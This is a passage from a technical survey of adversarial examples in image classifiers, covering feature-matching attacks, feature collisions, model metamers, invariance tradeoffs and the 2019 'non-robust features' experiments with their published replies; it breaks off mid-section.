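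### Networks with random weights

Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on untrained copies of CaffeNet to test whether networks learn this weakness from photographs or have it because of their architecture. One version had random weights, and another had random weights converted into orthogonal matrices, which stretch no direction more than any other. The table gives the average ratio of remaining to original distance.

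| Layer and pixel limit | Trained | Random, orthogonal | Random, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, δ = 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| FC7, δ = 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| FC7, δ = 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Convolution 2, δ = 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

At FC7, the orthogonal network was as easy to attack as the trained one. The plain random network was harder to attack at small δ, perhaps because its matrices stretch directions unequally, which makes the search harder, but the difference had disappeared by δ = 25. The researchers concluded that a network's structure may be one significant factor in its vulnerability.

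Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit on how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input. An orthogonal matrix never lengthens a vector, so a convolution with orthogonal filters can enlarge a change only because neighbouring patches share pixels. With orthogonal filters of CaffeNet's sizes, the limits multiply to at most 405 by FC7, leaving out pooling and normalisation, compared with about 198,000 for the trained AlexNet. The attack does equally well in both cases, so a large product of limits can't be what makes features easy to match.

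The experiment shows that a network can have this weakness without ever being exposed to photographs, and that ordinary training doesn't remove it. It doesn't show that training is irrelevant. The ratio compares the remaining distance with the distance between source and guide, and an untrained network may give all photographs fairly similar features, so that the attack has to change them less. "The guide's class" and "the guide's neighbours" also mean little in a network that has learned no classes. Moreover, training can make a network of a given design harder to attack, as the adversarially trained encoders of Croce and colleagues demonstrate.

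*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) later showed that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth very probably have an adversarial example near any given input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduced the distance to the order of ‖x‖/√n for an input x with n coordinates, which is essentially the smallest possible, but its proof covers smooth relatives of ReLU and not ReLU itself. Neither theorem explains the Toronto result, because both concern flipping the sign of a single output, which is much easier than matching 4,096 features, and both require the number of channels to grow with the size of the image, whereas a colour photograph has three.

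### Testing the linear explanation

If Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many tiny effects add up, also covered feature matching, the attack should still work on a linear copy of the network. Sabour and colleagues made such a copy around each source image:

f(x) ≈ f(s) + J(x − s)

where J, the Jacobian, holds the slope of every feature with respect to every pixel value at s. They then solved the same problem, with the same limit δ, using the approximation in place of f. The resulting images never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance. The full attack, which recalculates the slopes as it goes, reached 50% or less at every layer down to the second convolutional one.

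So the slopes at the source poorly predict where the features will be once the pixels have moved as far as δ allows. That counts against the simplest form of the linear explanation, but the test is harsher than it seems because the values at FC7 come out of a ReLU. If a unit is switched off for the source, its slope there is zero, and the linear copy can never switch it on. If the source and guide activate entirely different units, with equal total strength, even a perfect solution in the linear copy can only silence the source's units, which leaves 1/√2, or 71%, of the original distance. The full attack can switch units on, and the 12% overlap at FC7 shows how much switching it does. Class scores have no ReLU after them, so this limit doesn't apply to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about labels.

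Linearity has in fact done well as an explanation of label changes in random networks. According to *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022), it is the basis of several of the existence proofs. Daniely and Mehalel's argument shows how this works. With high probability, the output at the original image is no larger than some constant a, and its gradient has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient that far therefore changes the output by at least

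(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the sign flips. The network only has to be nearly linear over a short distance, one that doesn't grow with the image. Matching features at δ = 10 can involve far longer moves, and a network can be close to linear over the short distance without being so over the long one.

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, found more linearity when they matched features in a later network, ImageBind, which uses a large CLIP encoder and has no ReLU at its output. The slopes predicted small feature changes well, and the similarity of the features changed roughly linearly along a straight line from an original image to its altered version. But they had already found the altered image by running the full attack, which took thousands of small steps, so the straight-line result doesn't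 show that the slopes at the original image would have been enough to find it.

### Failures and other networks

The attack was less reliable on small or hand-drawn images. On LeNet, an early convolutional network, it worked for some MNIST digits and some 32-by-32 colour photographs. For others, the researchers had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. They suggest the cause may be the network's depth, the area of the image that each unit covers, or the type of image.

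Image size is another candidate. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in untrained networks, the distance to the nearest adversarial example, relative to the input's norm, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of input coordinates. An MNIST digit has 784 coordinates and a CaffeNet input has 154,587, so the digit would need a relative change about 14 times as large. However, this rule applies to changing the network's label, and matching features may scale differently.

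Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had similar difficulty when they used the attack against their own defence, which classifies an image by the labels of the training images with the nearest features at each layer. They matched features at the first layer, and their guide was the image from another class whose features at that layer were already closest. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with pixel changes limited to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and on 70% of photographed house numbers with a limit of 0.1. The successful images either looked ambiguous or had visibly turned into the wrong digit. The choice of layer probably explains part of the difficulty, since early layers are also hard to match in large photographs.

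The attack also had trouble, for reasons unrelated to resolution, with a CaffeNet trained further to recognise photographic styles. It could still match the network's class scores but often couldn't get close to the guide at FC7. Sabour and colleagues suspect that the extra training distorted FC7 so much that distance there was no longer a useful target.

Altered images also lost much of their effect on networks other than the one they were made for. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of them, usually not as the guide's class. This is expected if the attack matches coordinates that are meaningful only within one network. Later attacks transferred better to other networks by choosing the layer for that purpose. The attack in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* moves a single layer's features towards those of a target image. It beat competition-winning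 methods by over 30% on measures of whether other networks gave the intended class. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) found that the best layers separate the classes well without being too closely tied to the original network's output.

### Retests on later networks

The central result, that an almost invisible change can give an image the features of another, also holds for vision transformers. Salman and colleagues reproduced it on ImageBind, BEiT, DeiT, Swin and others. In ImageBind, the features changed about 100 times faster along the attack's direction than along random ones. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) altered photographs of parachutes and golf balls so that their ImageBind features matched the average features of other classes. Accuracy on the altered photographs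 was 0%.

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, tested the attack on medical images, limiting the change to each pixel as in the original experiment. On photographs of the retina, changes of at most 0.02, or about 5 out of 255, reduced a transformer's accuracy in grading diabetic eye disease from 81.3% to 6.0%. The transformer gave the altered image the target's true grade 76.4% of the time. This is well below the Toronto figures, but the transformer misgrades almost a fifth of unaltered images, so even a perfect match with the target's features would often have missed the true grade.

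Convolutional networks for image search are also vulnerable. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) altered a picture of a flower so that searching with it would return the results for a different, private picture. Their method usually matches a summary of the activations over the whole image. When they instead matched every activation at every position, parts of the private picture, which was meant to stay hidden, could show up in the flower. The altered picture could also produce the wrong features if the search engine resized it with a different program or to a different size than the attack had used, because the alterations are mostly fine detail, which programs treat differently when shrinking an image. Blurring the image before shrinking it, as part of the optimisation, made the attack less sensitive to these differences.

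## Different images with identical features

The Toronto attack limited how far each pixel could differ from the source photograph. Without that limit, two images can look nothing alike and still have the same features. Such images are *colliding inputs*, and the set of all inputs that give a network the same activations or output is a *pre-image*. Later layers can't separate colliding inputs, because they receive only what earlier layers pass on.

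### A worked null space

Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, and its weight matrix W has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The outputs are x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃. The inputs (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.8, 0.4) both give (1.1, 1.2). They differ by 0.5 × (1, 1, −1), and adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to an input leaves both outputs unchanged. The changes that W turns into zero form its *null space*, which here is a line. If inputs must stay between 0 and 1, the inputs that give (1.1, 1.2) run from (0.1, 0.2, 1) to (0.9, 1, 0.2). In general, a matrix with n inputs and m outputs has a null space of at least n − m dimensions.

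ReLU can expand the pre-image from a line segment to a flat, two-dimensional region. Suppose the layer subtracts 1.15 from each output and then applies ReLU. Both inputs now give (0, 0.05). The first unit outputs 0 whenever its value before ReLU isn't positive, so a colliding input needs only x₂ + x₃ = 1.2 and x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1.15. For example, (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) isn't on the original line, but it now collides with the other two inputs.

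Pooling and subsampling discard information too. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, so changes to the smaller values have no effect as long as none of them exceeds it. Subsampling can drop a single spike, as in Azulay and Weiss's example, so that the signal produces the same output as a blank one.

For a whole network, counting is enough to prove that different images can have identical features. AlexNet turns 150,528 pixel values into 4,096 penultimate features. With 8 bits per pixel value there are 2^1,204,224 possible images, and with 32 bits per feature there are at most 2^131,072 feature vectors, so an enormous number of images must have the same feature vector as another image. Counting can't establish whether these images look different to people, or how to find them.

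### Approximate collisions from ReLU

*Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) describes the shape of the set of inputs that a ReLU layer maps to the same features. Suppose a layer has d inputs and a target image activates N₊ of its units, where N₊ is smaller than d. A colliding input must give those units the same values, which sets N₊ equations, and must keep the other units off. The colliding inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides, in a space of at least d − N₊ dimensions. The polytope is convex, so any weighted average of two colliding inputs also collides.

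To find a corner of the polytope, the researchers chose one unit that was off for the target and made its value before ReLU as negative as possible. They held the other off units near zero and the on units near their target values. Choosing a different unit gives a different corner. The features match only approximately because the optimiser does not meet these conditions exactly.

On MNIST, a search starting from an image of another digit found five polytope corners that collided with a 7 at the first hidden layer, though none looked like a 7. The network classified all 2,000 random mixtures of the corners as 7, with a confidence of 1.0 after rounding. On ImageNet, the search matched features at the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The network assigned all 2,000 mixtures from each polytope to the target's class, with average confidence between 0.963 and 0.996. The corners of these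 polytopes were 12% to 24% as far apart as the average pair of ordinary photographs.

The corners were plainly different from the target, but they differed from one another mostly in fine detail that people hardly see. To get more visible variety, the researchers limited the search to images blended from a library of 37 million real photographic patches, each 32 by 32 pixels. Starting from a picture of a church, they found a polytope that collided with a cleaver. Its corners differed visibly from one another, and the network still classified every mixture of them as a cleaver, with an average confidence of 0.80.

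The proof that mixtures collide applies when the pixels feed directly into the layer, as in the MNIST test. In VGG-16, thirteen convolutional layers come first, so the evidence there is the 2,000 samples. The researchers checked the samples' class and confidence but not their distance in feature space. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, had seen similar examples at least fifteen years earlier and doubted that the behaviour was new to experts. The regions of colliding inputs come from ReLU itself, so more training data can change their size but can't generally remove them.

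### Exact collisions from the weights

Many newer networks don't use ReLU, but they all have weight matrices. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, therefore looked for collisions in the weights. Their null-space search takes a direction φ from the null space of the first layer and adds it to an image x:

x′ = x + βφ

The number β sets the strength of the change. The method needs no optimiser and works for any task, including image segmentation. A convolutional filter is applied to one patch at a time, so φ is a patch-sized pattern. For the standard public versions of the trained networks, the table compares the null directions found with the number of values in a patch and the number of first-layer filters.

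| Network | Values in one patch | Filters | Null directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 64 | 299 |
| ResNet-50 | 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 | 64 | 84 |
| VGG-16 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 64 | 0 |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 768 | 13 |
| DeiT-Tiny (transformer) | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 192 | 576 |

AlexNet's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 363 values, which leaves 363 − 64 = 299 independent directions in which a patch can change without changing the filters' outputs. ResNet-50's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 147 values and has 84 such directions, one more than 147 − 64, so at least one of its filters is a linear combination of the others.

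These counts are more useful for the transformers than for the convolutional networks. A transformer's patches don't overlap, so an attacker can add a null pattern to one patch without affecting the others. In AlexNet and ResNet-50, a pixel belongs to several patches, and a change has to cancel out in all of them at once. Ozbulak and colleagues base their counts on an image "unfolded" into a list of patches, where a shared pixel appears several times, but in a real image every copy must have the same value. ResNet-50's first layer turns 150,528 pixel values into 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 activations, so counting dimensions doesn't guarantee a collision in that layer. Ozbulak and colleagues still show a photograph with a visible repeating pattern added, and report that ResNet-50's output is the same as for the original.

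The preprint also claimed that collisions are inevitable in any network containing a weight matrix with fewer outputs than inputs. The journal version of *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) limits that guarantee to the first layer. At a later layer, adding φ to the activations v leaves the output unchanged, but a collision also requires a real image that produces the activations v + φ, and there may be none. For instance, v + φ may contain negative values, which a ReLU cannot produce. Even when such an image exists, finding it means solving a system of nonlinear equations.

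Similarity measures based on features also fail to detect collisions at the first layer. When Ozbulak and colleagues compared 100 images with their colliding versions, LPIPS scored each pair as identical however strong the added pattern was, while PSNR, which is based on squared pixel differences, detected the change. Rounding errors make the collisions slightly inexact, but in ResNet-50 the leftover activations stayed below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

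Finding collisions is much harder if the inputs can take only two values, because a small step along the null space then usually leads to an invalid input. In *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) studied single layers with random weights, inputs of +1 or −1, and fewer outputs than inputs. If the activation function is constant above a low enough threshold, and the layer has few enough outputs relative to its inputs, a simple algorithm can find two very different inputs that push every unit past the threshold and therefore collide. If the function instead switches sign at many random points over a wide range, the researchers proved that algorithms that fix the input one coordinate at a time almost never find two colliding inputs that differ in a large share of coordinates. Their proof doesn't cover other algorithms. *Are Neural Networks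 Collision Resistant?* (2025) found that collisions between nearly identical inputs exist whatever the activation function.

### Swapping the content of an image

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) changed what an image shows, rather than laying a pattern over it. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers through steps that can be run backwards. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 numbers. The first 1,000, zₛ, are the scores for the ImageNet classes. The classifier doesn't use the other 149,528, zₙ, which the researchers call nuisance variables. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

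To attack it, the researchers took the class scores of image A and the nuisance variables of image B, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹( zₛ(A), zₙ(B) )

The resulting image looks like B, sometimes with coloured artefacts, but all 1,000 of its scores are identical to A's. Producing it takes a single backward pass. The researchers conclude that they can change the content of almost any image this way, but their evidence for "almost any" is a set of sample pictures. They did not test the claim with human viewers.

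An invertible network is unusual, so they also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152. They started from various images and used 3,000 optimisation steps to match all 1,000 class scores to those of another image. This is the Toronto objective applied to the class scores, without the pixel limit δ. The scores matched only approximately, but images with entirely different content again had nearly the same output.

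Such an image can show too much sensitivity or too much invariance, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose someone slightly alters a photograph of a bus so that a network gives it the same scores as a photograph of an ostrich. The network is too sensitive to the change from the original photograph, but it is also too invariant, because it gives the same scores to a bus and an ostrich. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that research had concentrated on comparisons with the original image.

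A classifier can have high test accuracy and still compute identical features for inputs from different classes. In one example, the task is to tell points on a small sphere from points on a large one in a space of many dimensions. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate can still get every test point right, because one coordinate contributes so little to the distance. An attacker can then move a point from the small sphere to the large one by changing only that coordinate, without altering the classifier's answer.

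### Why training leaves evidence unused

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is low when a network gives the correct label a high probability. Let I(y; x) be the information that an image x carries about its label y. An invertible network loses none of it, so

I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ)

The last term is what the nuisance variables add once the class scores are known. Minimizing cross-entropy increases only the first term. Once the scores predict the label, the last term is zero, and the loss gives the network no reason to use more evidence. The nuisance variables may still predict the label by themselves. On MNIST, a second classifier trained on them had an error rate of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the scores.

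Their remedy is to train that second classifier alongside the network. It tries to read the label from the nuisance variables, and the network learns to prevent this:

loss = cross-entropy(zₛ, y) − cross-entropy(second classifier on zₙ, y)

The network minimises this loss and the second classifier maximises it. Another term encourages the scores and the nuisance variables to be independent. On MNIST, the network's error rate stayed almost the same at 0.38%, while the second classifier's rose to 27.7%. Replacing one digit's nuisance variables with another's now changed the digit's style but not its identity.

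For a harder test, the researchers also gave the training digits a shortcut to the class that no longer worked at test time. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge indicated the class. In the other, each class had its own background texture.

| Network and training | Test errors, pixel removed | Test errors, textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
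| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

In a comparison of the two invertible networks, the new loss reduced error rates by 22 and 14 percentage points. The researchers highlight larger gains, of up to 38 points, but these include the benefit of switching from a ResNet to an invertible design. The new loss also leaves label information in the supposedly irrelevant variables. A second classifier that reads only those variables is wrong 27.7% of the time, while guessing among the ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time. The theorem behind the method assumes that these variables carry no information about the label, and that the change in test conditions doesn't make them more informative. The researchers tested the new loss only on MNIST and its variants.

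### Model metamers and human viewers

Vision scientists call physically different stimuli "metamers" when people can't tell them apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

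Each *model metamer* starts as random noise. An optimiser changes the pixels until the activations at a chosen stage of the network match those of a natural photograph, and nothing else constrains the image. The researchers accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the original and, on three measures, its activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of photographs matched each other. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and truck. If a network's invariances were like a person's, every metamer of a dog photograph would look like a dog to people.

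Metamers for early stages stayed close to the original photographs. On metamers for the last stages of ten standard vision networks, people scored close to chance (6.25%), while the networks recognised them as well as real photographs. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise. The participants' wrong answers had no reliable pattern, so people weren't consistently mistaking the metamers for some other object. Different optimisation methods changed how the images looked but didn't make them recognisable to people.

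Training networks without labels made little difference at the last stages. Training them on photographs repainted in random styles, which makes networks depend less on texture, also made little difference there. Speech networks had the same problem, with late-stage metamers that sounded like noise.

Adversarial training made the metamers from vision networks more recognisable in every variant, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs, and their scores were higher than they would be in a more open test because they had only 16 answers to choose from.

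Across 26 vision networks, the more robust ones tended to have more recognisable metamers, with a correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one that blurred its activations before subsampling to reduce aliasing had much more recognisable metamers than the one that began with filters modelled on the brain's visual cortex.

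How well other networks recognised a metamer predicted how well people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch comes from invariances peculiar to each network, beyond those the task requires. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this idea by making metamers for several networks at once. Such an image has to match the original's features in every network, so it shouldn't be able to rely on the peculiarities of just one. With four different convolutional networks, late-stage metamers stayed recognisable to other networks, which correctly classified about 42% of them on average, compared with less than 20% in most previous experiments. Ordinary transformers didn't benefit in the same way, and adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks classified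 poorly. The study evaluated the images using networks and image-quality measures, so it doesn't establish how well people would recognise them.

Researchers have since adapted the method to other systems. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that process graphs. *MAME* searches for metamers of human vision, using live feedback from viewers.

### Robustness that hides real changes

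Adversarial training can make a network ignore too many pixel changes, because some small changes alter the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied defences that make networks ignore these changes too.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns image x into a recognisable member of another class, and let x₂ be the resulting image. Pixel distance doesn't follow human judgement, so another image x₁ can be further from x than x₂ is and still show the same thing as x. A designer has to choose a radius ε within which the network must give the same answer.

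- If ε is no larger than ε*(x), the guarantee doesn't reach x₁, and the network may misclassify it.
- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the guarantee covers x₂, and the network gives it the old label although its class has changed.

If the network is robust at x, the first error is possible and the second is certain. A distance under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes would avoid this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify every image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

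In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in a natural photograph changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was invisible. A network that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple, but a network that responds to some of them may respond to one that people can't see.

The main experiment used MNIST, the only dataset on which networks resisted large changes at the time. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. None of the ordinary digits met that condition, and everyone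 gave the same label to 98 out of 100 of them.

The table shows the attack's success and, for digits that people had relabelled, how often three networks predicted the new label. The second network was adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Binary-ABS is a defence that compares each digit with learned models of the ten classes.

| Automated attack | Successful attacks | Undefended network agrees | Adversarially trained network agrees | Binary-ABS agrees |
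|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels changed | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| L∞ change of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ change of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The algorithm made these images without using any of the networks, so it didn't tailor them to the defended ones. The first and third attacks go beyond what the adversarially trained network was designed to resist. Editing by hand succeeded 26% of the time with a budget of 0.3 and 88% of the time with a budget of 0.4.

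A mathematical proof did not keep one published network from mislabeling altered digits. The proof guaranteed that the network would keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time, and only 12% on the hand-edited digits. The proof is correct, but it relies on the assumption that the right answer never changes within that limit.

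A network this insensitive can still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST digits are centred and clean, so the dataset contains few borderline cases that the network would get wrong. The data also contain patterns that remain predictive after very large changes. For example, the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after L∞ changes of 0.4.

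Tramèr and colleagues show the effect in a simplified task. One coordinate, x₁, is always +½ or −½, and its sign is the true class. A second coordinate, x₂, is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the cleaned-up training data. A classifier that uses only x₂ is highly accurate, and changes of up to 0.99 don't alter its answer. But changing x₁ by just over 0.5 can reverse its sign, and therefore the true class, without changing the classifier's answer.

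If designers know which patterns are irrelevant, they can vary them during training. The researchers tried this by rotating and shifting the digits and adding adversarial changes. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

These results seem to conflict with those of Feather and colleagues, who found that adversarial training made a network's invariances more human, but the two studies measure different things. A metamer matches the original's activations across a whole layer and can be any distance from the original, whereas the altered digits only have to keep the same predicted class within a fixed limit on pixel changes. The limit for the digits, 0.3, is also about 19 times the 4/255 that researchers often use for photographs, and a change of 4/255 rarely alters a photograph's subject. Larger limits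 can allow such alterations. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about small colour images, and point to defences that aim to resist changes of 32/255 on the same dataset.

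## Predictive patterns people cannot see: the relabelled-image experiment of 2019

Photographs, like MNIST digits, contain patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people, and tiny pixel changes can reverse some of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks learn these fragile patterns because doing so improves accuracy on new images, and that many adversarial examples work by altering these patterns. Their main evidence came from two artificial training sets.

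### Useful, robust and non-robust patterns

Ilyas and colleagues define a predictive pattern (they call it a "feature") as a function f that turns an image into one number. They rescale each f so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, two averages describe a pattern:

usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

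Here E is the average over images and their labels, and δ is any pixel change the attacker is allowed to make. A pattern is useful if the first average is positive. It is also robust if the second is positive, which means it still predicts the label when an attacker picks the worst change for each image. A useful pattern is non-robust if the second average is negative, because the attacker can then make it predict the wrong class.

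For a linear pattern, the difference depends on how much images vary. Suppose f measures an image's position along one direction of the input space, and images have a standard deviation of σ in that direction. Rescaling f to a variance of 1 divides it by σ, so an L2 change of size ε can move f by up to ε/σ. Ignoring the limits on brightness,

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε/σ

For example, if two patterns each have a usefulness of 0.4 and the budget is 0.5, the robust usefulness is 0.3 for the pattern with σ = 5 and −0.6 for the one with σ = 0.5. Ordinary training treats them alike because both reduce the loss equally well.

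The definitions are too broad. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) points out that every robust pattern has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real images, so every dataset contains non-robust patterns. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) makes one by adding a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one. An attack on this combination would flip only the useless part, so a new network could learn nothing true from the attacked images. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definitions express.

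### Photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. They then used PGD to alter every training image until this network assigned it to a chosen target class. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 steps per coordinate on the scale of 0 to 255. They relabelled each altered image with its target class, so to a person the set looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

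In one version, the researchers chose the target classes at random. In the other, the target was the next class on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". They repeated both versions with a perturbation budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
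| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class given the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where every training image labelled "cat" looks like a bird. A network that relied on visible patterns would therefore call an ordinary bird a cat. The new network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class only 16.2%. It must have learned what cats have in common from the small alterations, since the training set contained no cat photographs with that label.

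As a control, the researchers altered the images using an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change when an image changes slightly. A network trained on that set gave the shifted class 65.5% of the time and the true class 5.8%, so the wrong labels alone can't explain the result. The networks trained on the original versions of the two sets also scored 44% (next-class labels) and 55% (random labels) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected.

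So non-robust patterns can be enough for moderate accuracy, and a network can learn them even when visible patterns would also fit its training labels. The experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when both kinds of pattern indicate the same label, as they do in real data.

It also suggests why attacks transfer. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns, an alteration that reverses those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with next-class labels. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

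### Images rebuilt from robust features

For the second training set, the researchers tried to keep only robust patterns. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image x, looked for an image xᵣ with the same penultimate features:

minimise ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂

where g is the network's feature extractor. This is the Toronto objective without a pixel limit. The search started from a random training image, whose own patterns would on average have nothing to do with the label of x, and ran for 1,000 steps. The rebuilt image kept the label of x. As a control, the researchers rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features too, and these mostly still looked like their starting images.

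They then trained new networks on the rebuilt images without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test images, with and without an L2 attack.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
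| Ordinary, rebuilt from ordinary features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. The fragility of an ordinarily trained network therefore depends partly on the data. But the robustness still came from adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network supplied the features, and much of it was lost. Part of the loss comes from differences between rebuilt and real images. With a budget of 0.25, accuracy was 62.49% on rebuilt test images, about 14 points higher than on real ones.

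### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work in August 2019. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* by Goh (2019), concerned the set with random labels. Suppose a robust pattern has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but pushing each image towards its new label puts a little back: images labelled "cat" now average 0.1 and images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network can learn from that difference. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only ten patterns that were provably robust, and it scored 23.5% on real test images. (Goh compares this with 88%, which matches the original score for Restricted ImageNet. The one for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%.)

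With next-class labels, the same test gave 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. The leak can't raise accuracy here, because a dog labelled "cat" still has a value of about −0.9, so a model that learns this pattern predicts the wrong class. Goh concluded that this version of the experiment provides stronger evidence.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when their pixels are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, along with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the real test set. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothes, labelled with the digits an MNIST network predicted for them, correctly classified 91.04% of real digits. Wallace explains these results as distillation,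 because the labels come from a trained network and so contain information about what it has learned.

The original team replied to all the comments in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They accepted that a kind of distillation occurs, but argued that this supports their case, since a new network could not learn to classify real photographs from patterns that don't predict anything. The evidence for fragile patterns comes from comparing next-class labels with the control, because Wallace's result means that learning from wrong labels isn't evidence of them by itself.

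Nakkiran's reply went further, with adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. The attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the loss, f is the network to fool, t is the target class, y is the true class and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained for the same task. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with next-class labels, using an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 2.5. The second column of figures shows how often a freshly trained network also gave the target class.

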